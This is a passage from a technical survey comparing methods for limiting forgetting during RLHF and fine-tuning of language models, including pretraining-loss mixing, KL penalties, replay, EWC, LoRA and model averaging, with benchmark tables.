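The table gives scores for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on facts in a passage, and QuAC contains series of related questions about a passage. HellaSwag tests common sense by having the model choose the ending that fits a story. Translation scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The prompt includes solved examples in the few-shot setting but not in the zero-shot setting. The supervised model in the table is a separate baseline that was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations.

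| Test | Setting | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | few-shot | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | few-shot | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French to English | few-shot | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| QuAC | few-shot | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag | few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | zero-shot | 64.30 | 57.67 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
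| DROP | zero-shot | 27.53 | 15.79 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English | zero-shot | 38.92 | 36.90 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| QuAC | zero-shot | 42.55 | 45.22 | 34.52 | 41.60 |
| HellaSwag | zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

With solved examples in the prompt, the pretraining term recovered all the points that PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of those lost on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, PPO-ptx scored higher than GPT-3. Without examples, PPO-ptx remained 4.5 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 4.6 on translation and 12.3 on DROP. On DROP, the pretraining term recovered only 2.2 of the 14.5 points lost.

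The poor zero-shot result on DROP may come mostly from the style of the answers. DROP scores a response by its overlap with a very short reference answer, such as "25 to 44", so a model that has learned to answer in full sentences loses points even when it is right. The supervised model also scored far below GPT-3 without examples, but slightly above it with them, so it evidently could still do the task. Pretraining text would do little to correct the habit of answering in full sentences, because it rarely shows how to answer an instruction briefly.

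The tax was not smaller in larger models. The next table shows how many points each method lost relative to GPT-3 in the few-shot setting, where negative numbers are gains.

| Parameters | SQuADv2: PPO | SQuADv2: PPO-ptx | DROP: PPO | DROP: PPO-ptx | Translation: PPO | Translation: PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 10.8 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
| 6 billion | 10.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
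| 175 billion | 17.8 | −0.2 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 13.4 | 3.2 |

On all three tests, PPO reduced the largest model's performance the most. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, particularly as OpenAI tuned the learning rate less thoroughly for the largest one. But the benefit of the pretraining term was clearly not limited to small models.

The contractors rated PPO-ptx's responses about as highly as PPO's, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3. The contractors preferred the largest PPO-ptx model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so the pretraining term preserved most of the tested abilities without undoing the main purpose of RLHF. However, it made the model somewhat less truthful on questions that invite common falsehoods.

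### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

The KL penalty also discourages drift, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether simply increasing it could replace the pretraining term. They turned that term off and raised β in steps on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. Even at β = 2, 100 times the default, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward on held-out prompts fell substantially. At that setting, doubling the probability of a response subtracts 1.4 points from its reward, so the model can hardly learn what people prefer. With the pretraining term on, some values of γ restored both scores with little loss of reward.

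In this experiment, the scores did not recover even though the penalty used the original pretrained model as its reference. This suggests that the penalty did not fail merely because its reference was a frozen copy that had lost abilities during supervised fine-tuning, and so could not help the model recover them.

A better explanation is that the penalty applies only to the model's responses to the RL prompts. Of the customer prompts that OpenAI classified, 46% asked the model to write something, 11% to brainstorm and 8% to chat. Only 2.6% asked questions about a supplied text, the task that SQuADv2 and DROP test. More than 96% of the training data was in English. A weight change that harms French translation may therefore have almost no effect on the penalty, however large β is. The pretraining term covers a broad sample of web text, so its gradient is more likely to oppose such a change.

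Another weakness of the penalty is that it averages over responses from the current model, so it barely increases when the model stops writing something it used to write. Suppose the frozen copy answers a certain prompt in French 1% of the time and RL makes the model stop doing so. The KL divergence is then at least log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. If nothing else changes, the penalty at β = 0.02 lowers the reward by only 0.0002. A next-token loss on French text in the same context would rise without limit as the probability of French approached zero.

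A KL penalty can still prevent forgetting if it is applied to the right text, as it was with public web text in the Verilog test. The choice of text therefore seems to matter more than the choice between a KL penalty and a pretraining loss.

OpenAI kept both the KL penalty and the pretraining term. Even with the pretraining term, human ratings were best when the KL coefficient β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at β = 0 and β = 2. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) report that the reward kept rising in their ordinary PPO runs, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the responses, which had become longer and more uniform. Adding a KL penalty kept training stable for much longer.

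### Strength, amount of text and length of training

Ouyang and colleagues varied γ on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that values of 20 or more eliminated the declines in performance on SQuADv2 and DROP. Higher values also reduced the reward, since part of each update then goes toward a different objective. The best value varied somewhat between tests, but 27.8 worked well for models from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Human ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

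They also varied the amount of pretraining text while keeping γ constant:

| Pretraining texts per episode | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Pretraining loss often rose throughout training |
| 8 | Training took twice as long as without the mix |
| 32 | Better human ratings in early tests, but training took several times as long |

Using more pretraining texts per episode makes the gradient of the pretraining term less noisy without changing the term's average strength. If the texts are independent, sampling eight per episode instead of four halves the variance of the gradient estimate. Multiplying the gradient by 27.8 amplifies its noise along with the signal. With too few texts, each step depends heavily on which ones happened to be sampled, and over thousands of steps these errors can outweigh the term's protection against drift. OpenAI chose eight as a compromise between speed and pretraining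 loss.

The pretraining term also made training more stable and less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run of the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged.

Adding the pretraining loss slowed drift but did not stop it. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, with three random seeds. On SQuADv2 and DROP, the model started out better than GPT-3 and ended slightly worse. Training beyond 256,000 episodes did not improve the model in other ways, so stopping there avoided some of the decline on these datasets.

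Doubling the training time added little to the total computation, because RLHF was a small part of it. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. If half of the 60 went to the pretraining term, it added less than 1% to the computation used to make the model.

### Later versions

Zheng and colleagues, at Fudan University and ByteDance, adopted the pretraining loss a year later for a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters. They tested the model on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the model's scores, but mixing in pretraining data reduced the decline. It is not entirely clear what they compared, because they list the pretraining loss as part of their standard method, PPO-max, but report PPO-max and PPO-ptx as separate models.

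They also added a language-modeling loss on the preferred responses when training the reward model, much as Yang and colleagues later did. A better reward model could reduce harmful drift in a different way, by leaving fewer scoring errors for the model in RL to exploit.

Because the original pretraining data was unavailable, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) computes the term on the supervised fine-tuning data:

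$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PTX}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term keeps its name and form but now replays the demonstrations from the previous training stage, so it protects only the pretrained abilities that those demonstrations happen to use.

Other recipes from 2025 omit the pretraining loss. Two papers from that year reported very little forgetting in models trained by RL without it.

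### Forgetting when a model learns from its own answers

Both papers compare supervised fine-tuning with on-policy RL, in which the model trains on answers it has just written. Their main RL algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, so there is no model of human preferences.

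Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained small Llama and Qwen chat models, each on one of three tasks: following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle that combines given numbers to reach a target. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model. The researchers then measured the average drop on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and two safety tests. All figures in the table are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

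| Model | New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

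RL caused far less forgetting in all six cases, and the model learned more with it in three of them. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model more about following instructions. Lowering the learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then scored lower on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

These RL runs included a KL penalty, but the penalty does not explain the difference. Removing it noticeably changed the balance between learning and forgetting only when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used no KL penalty in their RL runs. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and using software tools, with different settings for each method. At the same score on the new task, RL preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. They saw the same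 pattern when they trained a robot-control model to pick up a can.

Both teams also tested which feature of RL limits forgetting, and both found that the deciding factor was training the model on its own current answers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training only on the model's own correct answers, without pushing it away from wrong ones, caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. An offline method that did use wrong answers behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler on-policy algorithm, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little.

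The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the difference to the source of the training samples. Supervised fine-tuning takes them from a target distribution, whereas RL takes them from the model itself. To see why this affects drift, suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, gives correct answer A 30% of the time, and gives correct answer B 10% of the time.

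| | Wrong | A | B | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| RL, ideal result | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.92 |
| Supervised, all demonstrations give B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.30 |

Both trained models always answer correctly. RL removes the wrong answers, and the reward doesn't favor changing the proportions of A and B. Training on the demonstrations, however, makes the model stop giving the correct answer it used to give more often. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with rewards of 1 or 0, RL converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model.

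They also argue that this divergence, measured on the new task alone, predicts how much a model forgets. In small networks that learned to tell odd digits from even ones, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, much more than any measure of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it explained 71%. They then constructed the labels for the digit task that would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL, so RL preserves abilities only because it tends to change a model's outputs less.

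Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 and some counterexamples. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on correct answers it had generated before training, its outputs changed less than when it trained on the larger model's answers, but it forgot more, losing 34.6 points on other tasks compared with 28.9.

That result is compatible with the success of self-generated replay, which covers many kinds of text. These answers covered only the new task, so they did not directly protect anything else, and they went out of date as the model changed. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting and took less computation than generating them at every step, as RL does.

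### Whether RLHF still needs the term

InstructGPT's results do not fit the finding that RL forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. Its PPO models also learned from their own responses and had a KL penalty, but the largest one scored 14 points below the supervised model on few-shot SQuADv2 and more than 8 points below it on DROP and translation, even though its own supervised stage had included pretraining data.

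The type of reward may explain part of the conflict. Once a model answers every question correctly, it earns the maximum reward of 1, and further changes can't raise its score. A learned reward model usually has no such maximum, so a longer or more agreeable response can always score a little higher, and drift continues for as long as training does. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof does not cover this case. InstructGPT also turned a raw pretrained model into an assistant, while the 2025 experiments started with chat models, so any alignment tax from that change was already part of their baseline.

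RL with checkable answers can also cause forgetting. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model learned to find paths between pairs of points through supervised training, then trained with RL on a different selection of pairs. Without a KL penalty, it overfitted the new selection and kept forgetting what it had learned from supervised training. Chen and colleagues saw a similar limit in a simulation that used bell curves instead of a language model. RL preserved the old behavior when the new target was close to something the model already did, but began to damage it as the target moved further away.

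A developer who trains an existing chat model on problems with checkable answers therefore has less reason to add a pretraining term, at least if the model can already solve some of the problems. The case for the term is stronger when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, when training is long, or when the starting model has had little training beyond pretraining. InstructGPT met all three conditions, and in its experiments a KL penalty alone was not enough.

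## Replay compared with weight regularization and model averaging

Several older methods limit forgetting by keeping the model's weights or outputs close to those of the starting model, instead of reusing its training data. Most of them use fewer resources than replay. How well they compare with replay depends on the metric and on how carefully each method is tuned.

### The alternatives and what they store

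Write θ₀ for the starting weights and θ for the weights during fine-tuning. The simplest form of weight regularization is the L2 penalty, which FLYP's authors used as a baseline under the name L2-SP:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + \lambda \lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2.$$

It needs a second copy of the weights and almost no extra computation.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, gives each weight its own penalty. In the form that *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses, with the notation adapted, the loss is

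$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The importance $F_i$ is usually the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability on old data, so EWC penalizes changes more for weights that strongly affect old predictions. EWC stores two extra numbers per weight and needs some old data to compute the importances. *MSSR* (2026) argues that replay is preferable partly because importance is hard to estimate reliably for billions of weights.

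Distillation penalizes changes in outputs instead of weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where π stands for a model's output probabilities and D is a measure of difference, often the KL divergence. The texts x normally come from the fine-tuning data, so distillation needs no old text, but it has to run the frozen starting model on every batch. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, estimate that this makes full fine-tuning 1.5 times as expensive.

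Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, B might have 32 columns and A 32 rows, so training updates about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA saves a lot of memory, and distillation also needs less extra memory because the frozen model is already loaded. But the product BA can change every entry of W, so training only a few parameters can still change behavior a lot.

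Model averaging leaves fine-tuning alone and interpolates afterwards:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}.$$

Model averaging needs the pretrained and fine-tuned weights but no further training. A developer can try many values of the interpolation weight α just by evaluating each averaged model, whereas every new replay fraction or penalty strength requires another training run.

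### Averaging against replay in RLHF

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared all of these except EWC on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model whose pretraining data is public. They first tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and then applied rejection sampling, a simple form of RLHF. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the researchers trained the model on the chosen responses.

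As the reward rose, translation from French and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. To test the remedies, Lin and colleagues went back to the ShareGPT model and trained it on the best responses they had already collected, adding one remedy at a time. The comparison therefore used supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers, not live RL.

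Lin and colleagues varied the strength of each method and plotted reward against benchmark scores, so that methods could be compared at the same reward. A single pair of numbers can make a weak method look good, because almost any method prevents forgetting if it also prevents learning. Every method reduced both the alignment tax and the reward, but the curve for model averaging lay above nearly all the others. In separate PPO runs, averaging also beat stronger KL penalties, which is consistent with the limits OpenAI found when it raised InstructGPT's KL coefficient.

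The replay runs added random pretraining text, in amounts from a quarter to four times the RLHF data. Replay gave a better trade-off than model averaging on reading comprehension, but a worse one on common-sense questions and translation.

### Did the replay sample cover too little?

Lin and colleagues suggest that replay did worse because it covered only a tiny part of the pretraining corpus, which left some abilities underrepresented. They give the size of that part as about 0.01% in the main text but about 0.03% in the appendix. The appendix lists 400 million tokens of RLHF data and 1.2 trillion tokens in the corpus, so the RLHF data alone would equal 0.03% of the corpus, and four times as much replay data would equal 0.13%.

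Replay can work even when its coverage is low. In one of Bethune and colleagues' runs with 1% replay, about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text kept the average pretraining loss nearly flat. Lin and colleagues' smallest replay sample was more than 150 times as large. The two findings are compatible if Lin and colleagues' replay also protected the average loss but, as in Thede and colleagues' runs, protected benchmark scores less well.

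The coverage explanation fits translation, since French is presumably a small part of a mostly English corpus. It fits common-sense questions less well, because any large sample of web text contains plenty of ordinary English about everyday things.

The starting point may matter as much. Lin and colleagues measured forgetting relative to a model already trained on ShareGPT. Averaging moves the weights back toward that model, but pretraining text contains little that resembles a chatbot conversation, so replaying it may not protect what the model learned from ShareGPT. Replaying some ShareGPT conversations alongside the web text would test this, and measuring pretraining loss would show whether replay had limited forgetting of the pretraining data, as it usually does.

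### Averaging some layers more than others

To explain why averaging worked, Lin and colleagues analyze a simple classifier that relies on several features, each of which sometimes fails. If two models do similar tasks using different features, their average can use both sets, so too many features are less likely to fail at once. The benefit disappears if the models use the same features. It also disappears if the tasks have nothing in common, because features for one task then don't help with the other.

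"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" argues that different language tasks share the most in a network's lower layers, which handle things like word meaning. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF in only the lowest third of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers, and keeping the RLHF weights in the rest, improved both the reward and the benchmark scores.

This led to heterogeneous model averaging, which uses a different α for each part of the network:

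1. Run RLHF as usual.
2. Have the resulting model write responses to the training prompts, and keep about 2,000 with high rewards.
3. Divide the layers into three parts, each with its own α, and fix the mean of the three.
4. Choose the three values that make the averaged model most likely to write those responses.

Lin and colleagues' method improved on plain averaging for all three RLHF algorithms they tried. Dividing the network into six or nine parts worked slightly less well, probably because the extra freedom let the model fit the reward too closely. Compared with no averaging, the method raised the win rate of Zephyr-7B-β, another open chat model, against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. They recommend a mean α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the RLHF weights a fifth of the total.

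### Why the methods fail differently

A model with two weights, a and b, shows where the methods differ. Both weights start at zero. The new task is solved when a + b = 1. Old abilities depend heavily on a and hardly at all on b, so the old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Fine-tuning changes both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the new task.

| Method | a | b | Share of new task learned | Old loss |
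|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% | 1.26 |
| L2 penalty, or averaging with α = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 20% | 0.05 |
| Light replay, or EWC with correct importances | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Light replay, or EWC, using old data that depend only on b | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 5.00 |

The L2 penalty applies equally to changes in every direction, so it restrains the harmless change in b as strongly as the harmful change in a. It can therefore protect old abilities only by giving up most of the new task. Averaging has the same effect here because it moves the weights back toward their starting values along the same straight line. *Forget About It* shows that an averaging step exactly solves a small L2-penalty problem with the starting weights as the target.

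Replay and EWC distinguish the two weights only through old data. If the model's output on the sampled old data never depends on weight a, both methods put the whole change into a and do more damage than plain fine-tuning. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues proved that this kind of failure is possible for replay. In real networks, EWC is also weaker because its importances describe the old loss only near the starting weights and treat each weight separately, while replay measures the loss on old data at the current weights at every step.

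Distillation, like InstructGPT's KL penalty, protects only what its texts exercise.

Averaging works only if there is a path of low loss between the two models. Suppose a network computes the product of two weights and the right answer is 1. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Fine-tuning usually stays close enough to its starting point for averaging to work, but longer or more aggressive training makes averaging riskier.

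### Comparisons on language models

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested replay, EWC and distillation on a task where forgetting builds up over years. They pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages collected in May 2013, then updated it one month of pages at a time until July 2024, for 440 billion tokens in all. They tuned the methods on only the first ten months, because a developer could not tune on future data. The table shows loss relative to a model of the same size trained from scratch on all the months at once.

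| Method | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Distillation from the previous month's model | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Peak learning rate that falls from month to month | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Replay, half of each month's tokens | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 |

Training on half replayed data beat EWC on both old and new months. Compared with simply lowering the learning rate, EWC did little better on old months and worse on new ones. Distillation made no visible difference, perhaps because tuning selected a very weak penalty. EWC and distillation also used more memory and time per token, and Li and colleagues did not adjust the comparison for this.

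Replay hurt performance where the old text was out of date. It increased the loss on documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, because the replayed pages were from before the library existed. It helped on documentation for NumPy, a much older library. EWC raised the loss on PyTorch documentation even more than half replay did.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) tested EWC on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the penalty strength chosen on validation data. EWC kept about 97% of what the model had learned on earlier tasks, compared with 92% without protection. But it learned the new tasks less well than any other method tested, and its overall score barely improved. The two-weight example suggests this result for a penalty that cannot separate harmful changes from harmless ones.

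In tests on image-text models, Mukhoti and colleagues got good results with weight regularization, and Suzuki and colleagues got good results with web-data replay. Their tasks and measures differ too much to rank the two methods.

### Does LoRA forget less?

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning at varying learning rates and finds that, for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model learns more and forgets less. Many developers expect LoRA to limit forgetting because it trains so few parameters, and an influential 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues reported that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. The 2026 paper reproduces that result when it compares the methods only at the learning rate where each learns best.

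LoRA did not reliably prevent forgetting in other studies either. It learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning in the mathematics test from *Forgetting in Language Models*, which used the same low learning rate for every method. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model learned clinical guidelines from synthetic text. With the smaller of two training sets, LoRA lowered the average score on general benchmarks by 6.0 points, full fine-tuning by 1.9, and full fine-tuning with 50% replay by 1.4. Replay lowered accuracy on the guidelines somewhat, and its small benefit on the general benchmarks shrank with more training data.

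LoRA does better in some comparisons. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings, but compared it only with five other methods that train few parameters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found much less forgetting with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in small text classifiers, but full fine-tuning still ended with higher average accuracy (64.5% against 59.5%) because it had learned more to begin with.

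### Methods that use only the new data

FLOW changes the weight of each training example instead of restricting the network. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, run the starting model once over the fine-tuning data and record its loss $\ell_i$ on each example. They then multiply that example's loss during training by

$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau),$$

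where τ is the median of the recorded losses. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. Examples that the model already handles well produce small gradients that agree with what it knows, so training on them more heavily limits drift.

They fine-tuned two small models on mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K. The general score below is the mean of the scores on common sense, MMLU and a programming test.

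| Method | Gemma 2 2B: general | Gemma 2 2B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B: general | Llama 3.2 3B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.1 | 24.5 | 48.9 | 26.0 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 39.2 | 63.4 | 37.9 | 67.0 |
| LoRA | 41.9 | 60.4 | 46.0 | 63.8 |
| L2 penalty | 43.4 | 62.9 | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| Averaging, α = 0.5 | 44.3 | 53.3 | 47.5 | 57.0 |
| FLOW | 44.6 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 65.6 |

FLOW kept nearly as much general ability as averaging and lost far less mathematics. But the rows show only one setting per method. Sanyal and colleagues fixed α at 0.5, and a larger value would have kept more of the mathematics. They also chose learning rates by GSM8K alone, which favors settings that learn a lot and forget a lot. The L2 penalty, which averaging beat in Lin and colleagues' curves, comes close to FLOW here. Sanyal and colleagues did not test replay, because FLOW is for developers who have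 no old data.

FLOW's drawback was clearer in image classification. A ResNet-50 network pretrained on ImageNet lost 42 points of ImageNet accuracy in standard fine-tuning on six other datasets and only 3 with FLOW, but its average accuracy on the new datasets was 86.3% with FLOW, compared with 91.8% in standard fine-tuning. Averaging with α = 0.5 did worse than FLOW on both measures, which may mean that loss was not low along the path between the two networks. FLOW should also work less well when the most useful examples in a dataset are unfamiliar ones, since it gives those the smallest weights.

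Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow PPO's limit on large updates. For each target token they compute the ratio r between its probability under the current weights and under a recent copy of the model, then maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\big)\big].$$

The clip function replaces a value outside the given range with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.28, once a token's probability has risen by more than 28%, it stops contributing to the gradient until the program refreshes the copy. The method therefore limits how fast the model changes rather than how far it moves in total.

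Ordinary training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions raised its average on mathematics from 20.1 to 36.8 and lowered its average on seven other benchmarks from 52.7 to 50.5. The proximal version reached 35.9 on mathematics and 59.3 on the others. Most of the gap between the two methods on the other benchmarks came from instruction following, where the score dropped from 78.1 to 33.5 with ordinary training and to 69.8 with the proximal version. After a short warm-up with ordinary training, the proximal version did better on mathematics, but its instruction-following score dropped to 33.1, apparently because of the warm-up.

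Zhu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at one fixed strength, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both averages. Riemer and colleagues tried several strengths and found a KL penalty highly effective, so a result from a single strength is weak evidence about the method.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) varied the main settings of every method it compared. Its own method uses a model with a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots that the new text activates unusually often. The model learned more and forgot less than with any tested setting of full fine-tuning or LoRA. The method replays no old text but requires a model built with such a memory.

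### Combining the methods

Riemer and colleagues tested replay and distillation together on four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model learned five tasks separately, such as simplifying text or writing headlines, from 1,000 examples per task. All runs used LoRA. The replay text came from a public web corpus, and the KL penalty applied to the fine-tuning examples. In the table, forgetting is the average drop on six general benchmarks, and gain is how much closer the model's answers came to the reference answers, both averaged over the four models.

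| Replay examples per new example | KL coefficient | Forgetting | Gain on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

Replay alone kept nearly all of the gain but left 5.4 points of forgetting, while the stronger KL penalty alone removed most of the forgetting but lost more than a quarter of the gain. Combining one replay example with the weak penalty led to less forgetting and a slightly larger gain than replay alone. Using three replay examples instead of one helped only a little more and doubled the computation.

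LoRA's 15.4 points of forgetting is a lot for so little training, and forgetting grew with model size, from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. The distillation result also differs sharply from that of Li and colleagues. One likely reason is that training on a thousand headlines mainly changes how a chat model responds to instructions, and a penalty on those same prompts can limit that change. Training on a month of new web pages changes the model in more scattered ways.

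*Forget About It* combined replay with averaging. Its method moves the weights partway back toward the starting checkpoint several times during training. Training continues from the averaged weights each time, so the model can recover what it needs for the new task. In a test where Qwen3-1.7B learned mathematics and then law, the method retained as much mathematics as averaging once at the end and scored 2 points higher on law.

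When the same model learned four text-classification tasks in a row with the total number of tokens fixed, its final accuracy was 78.4% with repeated averaging, 78.8% with 10% replay and 79.8% with both. In LoRA runs on the 14-billion-parameter version, repeated averaging scored 79.9% and replay 78.6%, but in smaller models the replay-based methods could do better. The replayed data came from earlier fine-tuning tasks, which, unlike a pretraining corpus, are small enough for a buffer to represent well.

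Other hybrids use importance estimates. *Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (2023) averages two models but keeps each weight closer to its value in the model for which it matters more. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds an EWC-like penalty to LoRA and improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting across a range of penalty strengths. The method reduced forgetting more when its importance estimates used a larger number of old datasets, so it depends on a good sample of old data, as replay does.

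Sanyal and colleagues report that adding FLOW improves both LoRA and the L2 penalty on Gemma. But in their results, FLOW alone had a higher GSM8K score and a higher general average than either combination.

The table summarizes each method's requirements and the most informative results.

| Method | Needs besides the new data | Extra cost | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data or a substitute | Grows with the replay fraction; doubles training at 50% | Far less forgetting than EWC over 113 monthly updates (Li and colleagues); behind averaging on two of three benchmark groups (Lin and colleagues) |
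| L2 penalty | Starting weights | Memory for one copy | Behind averaging across a range of strengths (Lin and colleagues); close to FLOW at one setting (Sanyal and colleagues) |
| EWC | Starting weights, importances and some old data | Memory for two numbers per weight; one pass over old data | Removed a third of the forgetting on old web pages, where half replay removed over 90% (Li and colleagues) |
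| Distillation on new data | Starting model | About 1.5 times the computation, less with LoRA | Cut forgetting from 15.4 points to 1.2 (Riemer and colleagues); no effect on web pages (Li and colleagues) |
| LoRA | Nothing | Less memory than full fine-tuning | Behind full fine-tuning once the learning rate varies (*Optimizer-Model Consistency*) |
| Model averaging | Starting weights | Evaluation of each α | Best overall trade-off in RLHF (Lin and colleagues) |
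| FLOW | Starting model's loss on each example | One pass over the new data | 5.4 points more general ability than standard fine-tuning on Gemma, for 0.8 points of GSM8K (Sanyal and colleagues) |
| Proximal fine-tuning | A recent copy of the model | Running that copy as well | 8.8 points more than standard fine-tuning on general benchmarks with Llama, for 0.9 points of mathematics (Zhu and colleagues) |
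| Replay with distillation | Old data or a substitute, and the starting model | Both costs | 2.0 points of forgetting with no loss of learning (Riemer and colleagues) |

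## Whether mixing brings back unwanted pretrained behavior

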